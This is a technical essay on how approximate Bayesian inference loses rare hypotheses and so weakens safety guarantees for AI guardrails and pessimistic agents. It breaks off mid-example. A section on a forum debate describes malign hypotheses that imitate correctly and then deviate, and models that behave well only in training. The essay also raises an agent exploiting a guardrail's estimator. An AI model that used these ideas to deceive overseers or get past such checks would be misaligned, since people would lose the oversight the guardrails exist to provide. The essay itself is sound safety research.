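A finite forward KL proves that q has dropped nothing the posterior supports, but it only weakly limits how far q can shrink a rare hypothesis. Suppose the forward KL is K and a hypothesis h has posterior p. The terms for the other hypotheses can lower the sum by at most p, so the term for h, which is p · log(p/q(h)), is at most K + p. Rearranging gives

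q(h) ≥ p · exp(−1 − K/p)

This is useful only if K is not much larger than p. If K is 0.1 and p is 0.001, q(h) could be smaller than the exact posterior by a factor of 7 × 10⁴³.

These measures are better suited to averages. If q is within ε of the posterior in total variation, the average probability of harm changes by at most ε. A guardrail that averages over hypotheses therefore gives nearly the same estimate when q drops h*. If h* gives the action a 90% chance of harm and the other hypotheses give it none, dropping h* lowers the average from 0.09% to zero, but it lowers the highest estimate among the credible hypotheses from 90% to zero.

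### A condition that preserves the bound

Bengio and colleagues leave open how to correct for approximation error, but a sufficient condition follows from their proof. Suppose that at every step, for some fixed c between 0 and 1,

q(h*) ≥ c · P(h* | D)

1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the exact posterior on h* never falls below δ · P(h*), by the argument from Ville's inequality.
2. In that case, q(h*) never falls below c · δ · P(h*).
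3. A credible set built from q contains every hypothesis with q(h) ≥ α, just as with the exact posterior. If α is below c · δ · P(h*), the set always contains h*, and its highest harm probability is at least the true one.

Nobody knows which hypothesis is h*, so a designer needs q to give every hypothesis in the class at least c times its exact posterior probability. This multiplicative lower bound holds exactly when q is a mixture that gives weight c to the exact posterior and weight 1 − c to any other distribution. If c is 0.01, 99% of q's probability can be misplaced, and its total variation distance from the exact posterior can be close to 0.99. The guarantee still holds if the designer divides α by 100, whereas an approximation with a total variation distance of 0.001 may lose it altogether.

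The drawback is that the guardrail becomes more cautious, because dividing α by 100 may let roughly 100 times as many hypotheses into the credible set. The derivation also assumes that the guardrail calculates each hypothesis's harm probability correctly and finds the highest one in the set.

Some approximations have no positive c. Bengio and colleagues mention that in the simplest case, q is a point estimate, ideally at the most probable hypothesis. Every other hypothesis then has zero weight, so the credible set has only one member, whatever the value of α.

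For the pessimistic agent of Cohen and Hutter, the hypothesis to protect is μ_E, the cautious copy of the truth. If the agent selects its hypotheses using q, and q(μ_E) is always at least c times the exact posterior on μ_E, the bound on the probability of failure becomes

(1 − β) / (c · c_E · w(μ))

The condition has to hold at every decision. If a randomised method violates it with probability η each time, then over a million decisions this adds at most a million times η to the risk of failure. To guarantee that the added risk stays below 1%, η must be below 10⁻⁸.

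Errors can also compound when a system uses q as the prior for its next batch of data. If each update leaves h* with at least c times the weight that an exact update of the previous q would have given it, the martingale argument still works, but the floor after k updates is δ · cᵏ · P(h*). A thousand updates lower the floor by a factor of about 23,000 when c is 0.99, and a hundred updates lower it by a factor of about 10³⁰ when c is 0.5. Evidence for h* may restore its weight, but the proven floor eventually drops below any fixed α.

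### The tolerances in numbers

If prior probability halves with each additional bit of program length, a 100-bit program has a prior of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹. A hundred bits is only about a dozen typed characters, so a program that fully describes the world would be longer and have an even lower prior. The table shows how accurate the approximation must be to keep the chance of failure to 1%, both in this case and for a pessimistic agent with w(μ) at 2⁻²⁰ (about one in a million) and c_E at 2⁻¹⁰ (about one in a thousand).

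| System | Exact posterior | Approximation with c = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrail, P(h*) = 2⁻¹⁰⁰ | α below 8 × 10⁻³³ | α below 8 × 10⁻³⁵ |
| Pessimistic agent, w(μ) = 2⁻²⁰ and c_E = 2⁻¹⁰ | 1 − β of 9 × 10⁻¹² | 1 − β of 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

A tight enough bound on total variation would also protect h*. If q is within ε of the posterior, q(h*) is at least P(h* | D) − ε, so ε has to be below δ · P(h*) − α. For the guardrail in the table, ε has to be below 8 × 10⁻³³. Double-precision numbers just below 1 are about 10⁻¹⁶ apart, so adding the weight of such a hypothesis to a running total near 1 would not change the total.

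These figures describe the lowest value the posterior on h* might reach. Once the data have raised the posterior to 0.1, a guardrail with α = 0.01 would keep h* in its set. But the designer doesn't know which hypothesis is h*, so they can't tell when it is safe to raise α.

### Finding rare hypotheses by sampling

A system could build q from independent samples of the exact posterior, if it could obtain them. The probability that n samples all miss a hypothesis with posterior p is (1 − p)ⁿ, so a 95% chance of drawing it at least once requires about 3/p samples. That is 3,000 samples when p is 0.001, and about 4 × 10³² when p is at the guardrail's floor of 8 × 10⁻³³. Drawing that many would take around 10¹⁶ years at a billion samples per second.

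A 95% chance of sampling the hypothesis is too low if the system draws new samples for each decision, because the chance of never missing it over a hundred decisions is only 0.6%. Reducing the chance of a miss to 10⁻⁸ per decision takes about 18/p samples, only six times as many. The number of samples needed depends mostly on how rare the hypothesis is.

Bengio and colleagues suggest searching directly for hypotheses that are both plausible and alarming, perhaps with a sampler that starts at a high temperature, which spreads its draws widely, and gradually cools. Suppose a sampler draws hypotheses in proportion to posterior times harm probability. In the earlier example where the product rule put the risk at 2%, it would draw h* a third of the time, so eight draws would be enough for a 95% chance of finding it, whereas sampling from the posterior would take 299. However, this sampler multiplies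 the chance of drawing any hypothesis by at most the reciprocal of the average harm probability. If that average is 1%, a hypothesis with a posterior probability of 10⁻³³ becomes at most 100 times more likely to be drawn.

Exact posterior samples are rarely available, so a statistician using importance sampling draws from an easier distribution q and weights each draw by the ratio of its probability under the exact posterior P to its probability under q. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2018), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, proved that accurate averages take roughly the exponential of the forward KL, exp(KL(P || q)), in draws, provided the logarithm of the weight usually stays close to its mean under P. With far fewer draws, the estimates are likely to be wrong. For example, suppose the system draws hypotheses from its prior, and the data have put nearly all the posterior on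 one hypothesis with a prior of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The forward KL is then about 69, so accurate averages take about 2¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰, draws, which is also the average number needed to draw that hypothesis once.

Even this sample size is meant for estimating averages, and it can be far too small for drawing a particular hypothesis. When q reduces the probability of h* from one in a thousand to one in a million, the forward KL is 0.006 and its exponential is 1.006, so by this measure q is almost as good as the exact posterior. But to have a 95% chance of drawing h* at least once, we need about three million draws from q, compared with about 3,000 from the posterior.

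### Starting with the mentor in charge

In the numerical example, the long mentor-led period that Cohen and Hutter propose could raise the weight on μ from one in a million to nearly one. The agent could then reach a 1% failure bound with 1 − β of about 10⁻⁵ instead of 9 × 10⁻¹².

This also raises the weight on the cautious copy, in proportion to the weight on μ. As the weight on μ rises from 2⁻²⁰ to nearly one, the copy's weight rises from 2⁻³⁰ to nearly 2⁻¹⁰, and the number of posterior samples needed for a 95% chance of finding the copy falls from about 3 billion to about 3,000. But the copy's weight cannot exceed c_E. If the code that recognises E takes 100 bits, a 1% failure bound still requires 1 − β to be below about 8 × 10⁻³³, even when the weight on μ is nearly one.

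The posterior on the truth, μ, may not get close to one either. Cohen and Hutter prove that the hypotheses in the agent's set all come to agree with the truth about what the agent will observe under the policy it follows. But if a group of hypotheses predicts the same results as μ for everything the mentor does, the mentor's actions cannot change μ's share of the group's weight. Suppose the group, including μ, has a combined prior of 2⁻¹⁵. The posterior on μ can then never exceed 2⁻⁵, or about 3%, while the mentor is in charge.

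An approximate method may also lose the copy during this period. If it keeps 300 posterior samples at the end, when the copy's weight is about one in a thousand, it has a 75% chance of losing the copy. The agent would then start its own career with a prior of zero on the copy.

### When the hypotheses themselves are approximate

Even if q keeps every hypothesis, a system may only approximate the hypotheses' predictions. Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan showed in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (2015) that keeping such errors small in total variation distance gives little protection. Under broad conditions, when the data are continuous and measured finely enough, an arbitrarily small change to the model in total variation can move the posterior conclusion almost anywhere in its possible range.

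A very small change to a hypothesis, as measured by total variation distance, can reduce its posterior weight to zero. For example, any particular sequence of 100 coin tosses has a probability of about 8 × 10⁻³¹ if the coin is fair. Suppose someone alters the fair-coin hypothesis by moving this probability from the sequence that occurred to the other sequences. The total variation distance between the original and altered hypotheses is only about 8 × 10⁻³¹, but the altered one has a likelihood of zero, so it loses all its weight. Similar changes to every hypothesis except one would put the entire posterior on that one.

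One objection is that someone has to see the sequence before removing it, so a modeller who fixes the hypotheses in advance would be very unlucky to make exactly this error. But the error remains possible if the modeller knows only that the model is accurate to within some total variation distance.

Another objection is that total variation is the wrong measure of closeness here, because Bayes' rule depends on ratios of likelihoods. If every approximate likelihood of the full data set is within a factor r of the exact one, the numerator for each hypothesis in Bayes' rule is at least 1/r times its exact value, and the denominator is at most r times its exact value. The approximate posterior therefore satisfies the multiplicative lower bound with c = 1/r², which is 0.01 for a tenfold error in the likelihoods. Owhadi and colleagues also found that inference is robust when only finitely many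 outcomes are possible. In the coin example, this holds only for changes smaller than the probability of the observed sequence, so the approximation must be more accurate with every toss.

### Could a better proof relax the tolerances?

In 2021, Michael Cohen announced his imitation-learning proof in an online post, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. The inner alignment problem is the danger that a learning process selects a model with aims of its own. In the Bayesian version, a malign hypothesis predicts the human demonstrator correctly until some critical moment, then makes a harmful prediction. Much of the discussion under the post was about how the guarantee depends on the prior probability of the true hypothesis.

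Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, gave an example with N decisions and N hypotheses, one of which is correct. On one unknown decision, every wrong hypothesis favors the same catastrophic action, and only the correct one conflicts with them. On each of the other decisions, one wrong hypothesis implies that the right action would be catastrophic. Because one hypothesis conflicts with the other N − 1 on every decision, the imitator must always ask the demonstrator, and the number of requests grows in proportion to 1/P(h*). An approximation that discarded the conflicting hypothesis each time would be right N − 1 times and cause a catastrophe once.

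Cohen accepted the conclusion, with a small correction for hypotheses refuted along the way, but thought the example unrealistic because most hypotheses more probable than the truth would get the first observations wrong. If each observation refuted about half of them, the number of requests would grow only with the logarithm of 1/P(h*). He expected the number of later requests to depend on the ratio between the prior of malign hypotheses and the prior of the truth.

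Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of learning, sketched an algorithm along these lines for two possible actions and hypotheses that make definite predictions. For each action, it adds up the prior weight of the surviving hypotheses that predict it. The imitator takes an action if its total exceeds the other's by more than the combined prior weight of all malign hypotheses, or if no surviving hypothesis predicts the other action. Otherwise it asks for help. The number of requests is roughly a logarithmic term plus the ratio of the malign hypotheses' total prior weight to a lower bound on the true hypothesis's prior weight.

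This rule tolerates small additive errors at first, because it depends on total weights. But each refuted hypothesis reduces the total, which eventually falls below the prior weight of the malign hypotheses. From then on, the imitator acts without help only if all the remaining hypotheses agree. If an approximation has dropped h*, the malign hypotheses can meet that condition by themselves.

Christiano thought the ratio might well be 2¹⁰⁰ or more, arguing that in models with a trillion bits, it would not be surprising if the intended model needed 100 more bits than a malign one. Cohen expected the intended model to be shorter, since a malign model has to compute both the truth and when to deviate from it. Christiano replied that a part can be more complex than the whole, because a short program can generate a longer one and run it. Neither offered a way to measure the ratio, so the discussion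 does not justify a looser tolerance for practical systems.

### Do practical learners inherit the guarantee?

Cohen's proof assumes exact Bayesian updating, and the discussion also considered whether this matters for neural networks. Evan Hubinger, who co-wrote the paper that introduced the term "inner alignment", objected that the proof assumed the problem away. He withdrew the objection after Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, pointed out that the Bayesian updating represented the training process, not the trained model. But Hubinger still thought that most of the danger lay in the ways gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks, differs from Bayesian inference. He argued that exact inference takes so much computation that developers with almost any amount of computing power would prefer a more efficient algorithm.

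Kosoy saw no sharp division and expected any effective learning algorithm to approximate Bayesian inference, in the sense that it learns from a reasonable amount of data relative to some sufficiently rich prior. Someone would still have to prove such a bound for a given algorithm, then add confidence thresholds to make it safe. In the comments on *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, one contributor argued that deep reinforcement learning already satisfies bounds of this kind, but that researchers don't yet know how to describe the right prior and the rate of convergence.

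Hubinger agreed that gradient descent must be doing something roughly Bayesian, but doubted that it would have the properties the proof needs. If gradient descent finds something like the single most probable hypothesis, it's hard to see how to get the top several from it. Cohen made a remark in the same discussion that supports this doubt. The error bound for a full Bayesian mixture grows with the logarithm of 1/P(h*), while the bound for a learner that always uses the most probable hypothesis grows with 1/P(h*) itself. With a prior of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the logarithm is about 69 and the reciprocal about 10³⁰. Both learners have a bound relative to the same prior, but the second uses only one hypothesis at a time, so its c is zero for all the others. So even if Kosoy is right about effective learning algorithms in general, the credible-set guarantee could still fail for a particular one.

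Kosoy suggested finding several probable hypotheses by training networks from different random starting points, or by adding noise to the training. Hubinger replied that networks trained by the same process tend to behave alike. The networks might all make the same mistake, and we could not tell from their number whether h* was among them.

She also proposed training a predictor on artificial environments drawn from a broad prior, and rewarding it for abstaining when it was unsure. Testing it in n environments could reduce the probability of failure to around 1/n. Hubinger objected that a capable model could tell training from deployment, for example from the date or news in the text it reads, and could then behave well only in training. Kosoy answered that realizability rules this out, because it lets the designer treat the real world as another draw from the same prior. Hubinger accepted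 that the difficulty lies in realizability under this definition, but questioned whether the assumption could hold in practice.

More recent work gives each of them some support. In *Almost Bayesian* (2026), Hennick and De Baerdemacker modelled the late stages of gradient descent as diffusion through a porous material. They found that for reasonable training settings, the local steady state, if there is one, is effectively a tempered Bayesian posterior over the network's weights, adjusted for which weights the training can reach. Tempering typically raises the likelihood to some power. If the power is two, a hypothesis that is a thousand times less likely than the leading one is treated as a million times less likely. The result is also local, so it does not guarantee any probability for a hypothesis in a region that training never reaches.

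## What is lost when an infinite set of hypotheses is cut to a finite one?

No computer can keep every computable hypothesis under consideration, however much time and memory it has. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued this in a 1963 criticism of Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a logic of inductive reasoning. Practical systems exclude far more hypotheses than Putnam's argument requires, because they work with a bounded class, a finite list or a random sample.

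### Putnam's diagonal argument

The argument concerns predictors. A predictor reads a sequence of zeros and ones and gives a probability for the next symbol. It is computable if a program can calculate that probability after any sequence. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, sets out two demands that Putnam made of a universal predictor. Its predictions should converge to the truth on every sequence that a program can generate, and it should itself be computable. No predictor meets both demands, because anyone can turn a computable predictor against itself:

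1. Calculate the probability that the predictor gives to a 1 as the next symbol.
2. If that probability is above one half, write a 0. Otherwise, write a 1.
3. Show the predictor this symbol and return to the first step.

A program can run the predictor and follow these steps, so the resulting sequence is computable. But the predictor never gives the next symbol a probability above one half, so its predictions never converge.

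Laplace's rule of succession is a simple computable predictor that estimates the probability of a 1 as the number of ones so far plus one, divided by the number of symbols so far plus two. Applying the three steps to this rule produces the sequence 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. The rule's estimates converge to one half, even though the sequence simply alternates. A predictor that can also detect alternation would predict this sequence well, but applying the same steps to that predictor would produce a more complicated sequence that it fails to predict.

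The argument implies that every computable Bayesian predictor has a prior that excludes at least one computable hypothesis. A Bayesian predictor averages the predictions of its hypotheses, weighted by their current posteriors. We can measure its errors by log loss, which is one bit when the predictor gave the symbol that occurs a probability of one half, two bits when it gave one quarter, and so on. Sterkenburg shows that the predictor's total loss exceeds that of any hypothesis in its class by at most log₂(1/w), where w is the prior probability of that hypothesis. A hypothesis that predicts the diagonal sequence with certainty has zero loss on that sequence, while the predictor loses at least one bit per symbol. After 1,000 symbols, w can therefore be at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. The same reasoning applies at every length, so w must be zero.

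The excluded hypothesis may not be needed in practice. The diagonal sequence depends on the details of a single predictor, so a natural process would be very unlikely to follow it by chance. But an opponent with a copy of the predictor could follow it deliberately, which lends some support to Bengio and colleagues' worry that an agent might learn to exploit the mistakes of a guardrail's estimator.

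### What Solomonoff's prior gains by being incomputable

In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that gives positive weight to every computable hypothesis. Such a prior cannot yield a computable predictor, by Putnam's argument. But if a computable process generates the data, the prior's predictions converge to the true probabilities with probability one. On any sequence, its total log loss exceeds that of each computable hypothesis by at most a constant.

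No program can build such a prior by listing all computable hypotheses and giving each a weight. It would have to identify which programs always give an answer, and Alan Turing proved that no program can do this in general. Solomonoff and later Leonid Levin avoided the problem by widening the class to include programs that may stop producing output at some point. A program can list every member of this wider class. The probabilities a member assigns may add up to less than one, and the shortfall is the probability that its output stops. A weighted mixture over the wider class also belongs to the class, and the probability it gives to any data is at least a fixed positive multiple of the probability under each member. This bound has the same form as the multiplicative lower bound that protects the guardrail, but it applies to the probability of data instead of the posterior on a hypothesis.

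The difficulty returns when someone needs a prediction. A program can keep improving a lower bound on the mixture's probability for a given sequence. But a prediction is the ratio of two such probabilities, and an estimate made from their lower bounds may rise or fall as the calculation continues. No program can work out in general how far that estimate is from the final value.

A user therefore has to stop the calculation at some point. If a computable rule decides when to stop, the result is a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it. Sterkenburg concludes that every computable approximation loses universal reliability, the one property that set the ideal apart. He adds that for any computable prediction method, we could choose a universal programming language and a set of limits under which that method counts as an approximation of Solomonoff's. So even if a system is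 called an approximation of Solomonoff induction, we can't infer from this which hypotheses it has kept.

Even the ideal version leaves out the possibility that the world is not computable. The statistician Mark Schervish remarked in 1985 that nature, as far as he knew, was not "hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians".

Putnam also wanted a formal language rich enough to express all of empirical science. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) shows how much harder this makes the problem. It starts from a framework that Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir published in 1982, which assigns probability one to every truth of arithmetic and zero to every falsehood. A formula of arithmetic that defined these probabilities would also define which sentences of arithmetic are true, and Alfred Tarski proved that no formula can do that. It follows that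 no program can approach these probabilities even in the limit, as one can with Solomonoff's predictions. Basing the framework on provability instead of truth makes the probabilities definable, but they are still not computable.

One solution would be to restrict the language. Mercier and colleagues note that a computable prior of the original kind could cover only arithmetical sentences whose quantifiers have explicit limits. It could assign a probability to "Every even number from 4 to a million is the sum of two primes", but not to the same claim about all even numbers. They call this restriction "draconian" because arithmetic was included to express more hypotheses.

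### Limits on time, length and memory

A designer can make Solomonoff's approach computable by limiting the length of the programs and their running time. Suppose a predictor averages over all programs of at most 30 bits and allows each one a million steps per symbol. There are about two billion such programs, so each prediction takes about 2 × 10¹⁵ steps, or 25 days at a billion steps per second. Putnam's argument shows that no program within these limits can generate the predictor's diagonal sequence. A program can generate it by running the predictor, but this takes far more than a million steps per symbol.

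Cohen and Hutter's theorem already assumes that the true hypothesis and its cautious copy fall within such limits, so the diagonal argument does not undermine it.

AIXI, defined by Marcus Hutter, is an ideal agent that predicts with an extension of Solomonoff's prior and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) describes a version that runs on an ordinary workstation. This version replaces the set of all programs with prediction suffix trees. Each tree uses at most D of the most recent bits of the agent's history to select a probability for the next bit. Some trees always use all D bits, while others stop earlier when certain bits appear.

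The number of tree shapes grows extremely fast with D. The prior on each shape halves with every bit needed to write it down:

| Maximum depth D | Number of tree shapes | Lowest prior on any shape |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 26 | 0.8% |
| 5 | 458,330 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 7 | 4 × 10²² | 6 × 10⁻³⁹ |

An algorithm called context tree weighting nevertheless computes the exact average over all the shapes. It keeps one large tree of depth D and counts the zeros and ones that have followed each context. At every branching point, it gives half the weight to the possibility that older bits don't matter and half to the possibility that they do. For the second possibility, it multiplies the results from the two branches. Each new bit changes the counts along only one path, so the work per bit is proportional to D, even though the number of shapes is doubly exponential in D.

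Within this class, context tree weighting loses no support, because it keeps every tree shape, including those with a prior of 6 × 10⁻³⁹. An algorithm that settles on a single tree may discard the right one early and never recover, a danger that Veness and colleagues point out in an earlier method called U-Tree.

If the true hypothesis is outside the finite class, every hypothesis in the class can miss a danger completely. Suppose a warning light flashes at random about once in a thousand steps, and an explosion always follows after a fixed delay. If the delay is longer than the trees' memory of D bits, the last D bits before an explosion look like the last D bits before any other step. After enough data, every tree in the class gives the explosion a probability of about 0.1%, although the true probability at that moment is 100%. Even a guardrail that used the highest estimate from all the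 trees would report about 0.1%. More data would only bring the estimates closer to this figure.

Veness and colleagues tested the agent on small problems such as mazes, noughts and crosses, and a simplified form of poker, and it came close to optimal performance given enough experience. It also learned to avoid walls and run from ghosts in a version of Pac-Man with about 10⁶⁰ possible states. The researchers acknowledge that the agent will do badly in any environment that trees of limited depth cannot predict well, and that expecting it to cope with real images or audio would be unrealistic. The good scores show that the class was adequate for the test problems, but they are weak evidence that it would be adequate in a world with longer delays.

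The agent can miss a hypothesis when planning even if it kept that hypothesis when learning. To choose an action, it simulates possible futures by sampling from the average over trees. In the Pac-Man experiment, it ran 500 simulations for each choice. If it predicted a one in a thousand chance of disaster from an action, and all 500 simulations tried that action, there would be a 61% chance that none of them contained a disaster.

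### Cutting a Dirichlet process to 20 components

Statisticians face a similar choice when they use a Dirichlet process to sort data into clusters without fixing the number of clusters in advance. A draw from the process has infinitely many components, each with its own location and weight. The weights come from repeatedly breaking a stick of length one. The first component gets a random fraction of the stick, the second gets a random fraction of what remains, and so on. When the concentration parameter α is 1, each break removes half of the remaining stick on average.

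A computer has to stop after N components, and the usual method gives all of the remaining stick to the last one. With α at 1, the expected length left after 20 breaks is 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million, so it seems that little can go wrong. In 2001, Hemant Ishwaran and Lancelot James gave a bound on the error. For n data points, they approximated it as

4 · n · exp(−(N − 1)/α)

The bound limits the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities that the truncated and full priors give to the data. This sum is twice the total variation distance. With 20 components and 1,000 data points, the bound is about 2 × 10⁻⁵.

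This figure is somewhat too optimistic, because the formula uses the typical length of stick left after 19 breaks, which is about 6 × 10⁻⁹. The average is about 2 × 10⁻⁶, several hundred times longer, because a few draws leave an unusually long piece. Accounting for the whole distribution of lengths gives a bound of about 0.007, which is still small enough for most statistical purposes.

The more serious limitation is that the bound averages over worlds drawn from the prior. Under the prior with α at 1, a sample of 1,000 data points contains about 7.5 components on average, and the probability of more than 20 is below 1 in 100,000. A world with 21 equally common components therefore contributes almost nothing to the average, yet if that is the actual world, the truncated prior excludes it. The full process gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of a 21-component mixture, provided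 that its prior on locations is broad enough. The truncated process allows at most 20 components, so it gives zero probability to every small enough neighbourhood of a mixture with more.

Suppose a machine has 21 equally common kinds of fault, and only one of them injures people. A model with 20 components has to treat two kinds as one. If it merges the dangerous kind with a harmless one, it will estimate the risk of injury from the dangerous fault at half its true value. Observing more faults cannot correct this, because the model has no spare component to separate the two.

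### How a particle filter discards a hypothesis for good

In the cases so far, a designer fixed the limits before any data arrived. A particle filter instead uses the data to select which hypotheses to keep. It first draws a fixed number of hypotheses, called particles, from the prior. As each observation arrives, the filter multiplies each particle's weight by the likelihood of that observation under that particle.

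After a while, a few particles usually hold nearly all the weight, a problem statisticians call degeneracy. The standard remedy is resampling. The filter draws a new set of particles from the old one, choosing each with probability proportional to its weight, and then gives them all equal weights. This copies heavy particles several times and tends to eliminate light ones.

Degeneracy is severe when each observation carries a lot of information. In 2008, Chris Snyder and colleagues studied particle filters for problems such as weather forecasting, where a hypothesis is a complete state of the atmosphere. They found that the number of particles needed grows exponentially with the variance of the log-likelihood across particles. In a simple example with 200 independent quantities, the filter needed at least 10¹¹ particles. Peter Bickel, Bo Li and Thomas Bengtsson proved the same year that unless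 the number of particles grows exponentially with the size of the problem, a single particle ends up with almost all of the weight.

Resampling makes early evidence irreversible. Suppose that a hypothesis under which some action causes harm has prior odds of 1 to 1,000 against a harmless rival. Early data favour the rival by 100 to 1, and later data favour the harm hypothesis by 10⁸ to 1. A filter with 1,000 particles resamples once, between the two batches:

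| Stage | Exact odds on harm | Exact probability | Particles with the harm hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 1 : 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 on average |
| After the early data | 1 : 100,000 | 0.001% | 0.01 on average |
| After the later data | 1,000 : 1 | 99.9% | None in about 99% of runs |

Exact inference recovers from the misleading start and ends with a probability of harm close to 1. In about 99 runs out of 100, the filter has no copy of the harm hypothesis when the later data arrive, so its estimate stays at zero. In the remaining run, a copy survives and the filter's estimate also ends close to 1.

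Exact Bayesian inference gives the same answer whatever the order of the data, but the filter does not. If the strong evidence for harm came first, the filter would end up certain of harm in about 63% of runs, which are the runs whose initial draw included the hypothesis. With the weak evidence against harm first, it ends up certain of harm in 1% of runs.

More particles would help, but the number needed depends on how low the posterior falls. At its lowest point, the harm hypothesis has a posterior of about one in 100,000, so the filter would need about 300,000 particles for a 95% chance of keeping it. With only two hypotheses, a filter would be unnecessary because a computer could track both weights exactly. The problem arises when the harm hypothesis is one of too many to list and the designer does not know which one to watch.

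Averaging over many runs would not reveal the problem either, because the filter's estimate of each hypothesis's weight is correct on average before it turns the weights into probabilities. In this example, about 99 runs in 100 give the hypothesis zero weight, and the other gives it a weight roughly 100 times too high. A system that relies on a single run will almost always get zero.

### Hypotheses proposed by a language model

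Another way to get a finite list is to ask a language model for one. In a method the computer scientist Kevin Ellis described in 2023, a language model proposes hypotheses in ordinary English, and the system weights them by their prior and by how well they explain the data. Such a list can draw on what the model has learned from human writing, so it can contain better hypotheses than a random sample of programs.

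The weights cannot make up for a missing hypothesis. If a language model proposes the right hypothesis once in every thousand tries, 50 independent proposals will miss it 95% of the time. Bayes' rule then divides all the probability among the hypotheses on the list, and the best of them may end up close to 100% even if every one is wrong. Proposals from the same model also tend to resemble one another, so 50 of them cover fewer possibilities than 50 independent ones would.

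*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) uses lists of this kind to play 20 Questions. A language model first names up to 50 animals. After each answer, it scores how well each animal fits all the answers so far. The system deletes animals that score below 0.2, then prompts the model for new candidates.

Bayes' rule would keep the probability of these late additions at zero. Filbry and colleagues break the rule on purpose so that the model can include animals it missed at the start. An animal that the system deleted by mistake can also return, but only if the model generates it again.

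In a test with 40 target animals, models that did not reason step by step ended up assigning the right animal a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than an ideal Bayesian reasoner did. Step-by-step reasoning closed much of the gap. A reasoning model that did everything itself, keeping a private list of at most 10 animals, identified the animal about as often as a more elaborate system that kept an explicit list and did the calculations outside the model.

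These scores do not isolate the failure that matters most here, which is leaving the right animal off the list. Filbry and colleagues measure the accuracy of the updates with the forward KL divergence, but the ideal reasoner in this game uses the same list of animals as the model, so the divergence can be zero even when the right animal is missing. The final probability on the right animal falls to zero when the model fails to propose it, but it also falls when the model proposes it and weighs it badly. To separate these two failures, an experiment would have to record how often the list includes the right animal. Success with 10 animals is also weak evidence of how well a model handles rare hypotheses, because a player can win most games by considering only likely answers.

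In a second experiment, the model received a complete list and still eliminated hypotheses that it should have kept. Filbry and colleagues invented families of proteins and gave the exact distributions from which experimental results would come, chosen so that the posterior has no simple formula. In one case with four proteins, they told Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, to reason about the distributions without simulating them. They then repeated the test and let the model write and run code:

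| Protein | Reference posterior | Reasoning, no simulation | Reasoning with code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 0.360 | 0.546 | 0.372 |
| Glycorectin | 0.216 | 0.454 | 0.214 |
| Luminase | 0.162 | 0.000 | 0.148 |
| Somatoplexin | 0.261 | 0.000 | 0.266 |

Without simulation, the model gave zero probability to two proteins that together had a 42% chance of being the right one. It ruled them out because a certain attribute was negative on average for both, while the results suggested a positive value, but it didn't allow for the variation around those averages.

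When the model could use code, it wrote a correct simulation and came very close to the reference posterior. This is good evidence that tools can prevent a capable model from discarding hypotheses through careless arithmetic. But the simulation covered only the four proteins on the list, and more accurate calculation cannot add hypotheses that the list leaves out.

### The catch-all hypothesis

*Bayesian learning* (de Heide, 2021) describes the philosopher Abner Shimony's suggestion for leaving room for hypotheses that nobody has thought of yet. Shimony wanted inference to cover only the hypotheses that people have seriously proposed, plus a catch-all hypothesis that none of them is true. A newly proposed hypothesis takes its prior from the catch-all's share. Without a catch-all, a standard Bayesian gives all of the probability to the original list, so any hypothesis added later has a probability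 of zero forever.

Bayes' rule needs a likelihood for every hypothesis, but the catch-all hypothesis has no definite one. Its likelihood would be the average of the likelihoods of all the hypotheses it contains, weighted by their priors, and that average can't be calculated because nobody has stated those hypotheses.

The missing number, the probability of the data under the catch-all, can make a large difference to the posterior. Suppose the listed hypotheses have a combined prior of 99% and give the data an average probability of 0.001, while the catch-all has a prior of 1%. The catch-all's posterior is then anywhere from zero, if the data are impossible under it, to 91%, if they are certain under it. The data alone don't determine where in this range it falls. A system can still calculate which of any two listed hypotheses the evidence favours and by how much, because the catch-all cancels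 out of the odds between them, but it cannot calculate how probable either one is.

The philosophers Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn call their version of the idea open-minded Bayesianism. They use symbols for the catch-all's prior and likelihood and carry them through every calculation. De Heide objects that the meaning of these symbols is unclear. If the prior is a definite but unknown number, it limits how much probability new hypotheses can take, but if it has no definite value, it may impose no limit.

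A guardrail would also need the probability that a proposed action causes harm if the catch-all is true. Setting this probability to one would block every action while the catch-all stayed in the credible set, and setting it to zero would give no protection. The designer could instead give the catch-all a definite model, such as one in which all data are fair coin tosses. The calculations would then work, but the catch-all would be just another hypothesis on the list, and the hypotheses it was meant to represent would again have probability zero.

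## Which hypotheses do variational approximations leave out?

Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution, such as a normal distribution, without needing a list of hypotheses. The simpler distribution usually gives every hypothesis some positive probability, but that probability can be far too small to affect any decision.

### The evidence lower bound

The designer first chooses a family of distributions that a computer can easily sample from and evaluate. An algorithm then searches the family for the member q with the lowest reverse KL divergence from the posterior. It can't calculate this divergence directly, because that would require P(D), the sum over all hypotheses in Bayes' rule. But substituting Bayes' rule into the definition of reverse KL and rearranging gives

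log P(D) = ELBO(q) + KL(q || P)

where ELBO(q) is the average, over hypotheses drawn from q, of log( P(h) · P(D | h) / q(h) ).

Statisticians call P(D) the evidence. KL divergence is never negative, so ELBO(q) is at most log P(D), hence the name "evidence lower bound". As Wang and Blei (2017) explain in *Frequentist Consistency of Variational Bayes*, log P(D) doesn't depend on q, so maximising the ELBO minimises the reverse KL. A computer can estimate the ELBO by sampling from q, without knowing P(D).

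Variational inference can leave out a hypothesis for two reasons. The approximating family may contain no distribution that covers it along with the others, or covering it may barely improve the objective.

### A posterior with two modes

Suppose each hypothesis is a value of one unknown number, θ, and the posterior is

0.9 · N(0, 1) + 0.1 · N(20, 1)

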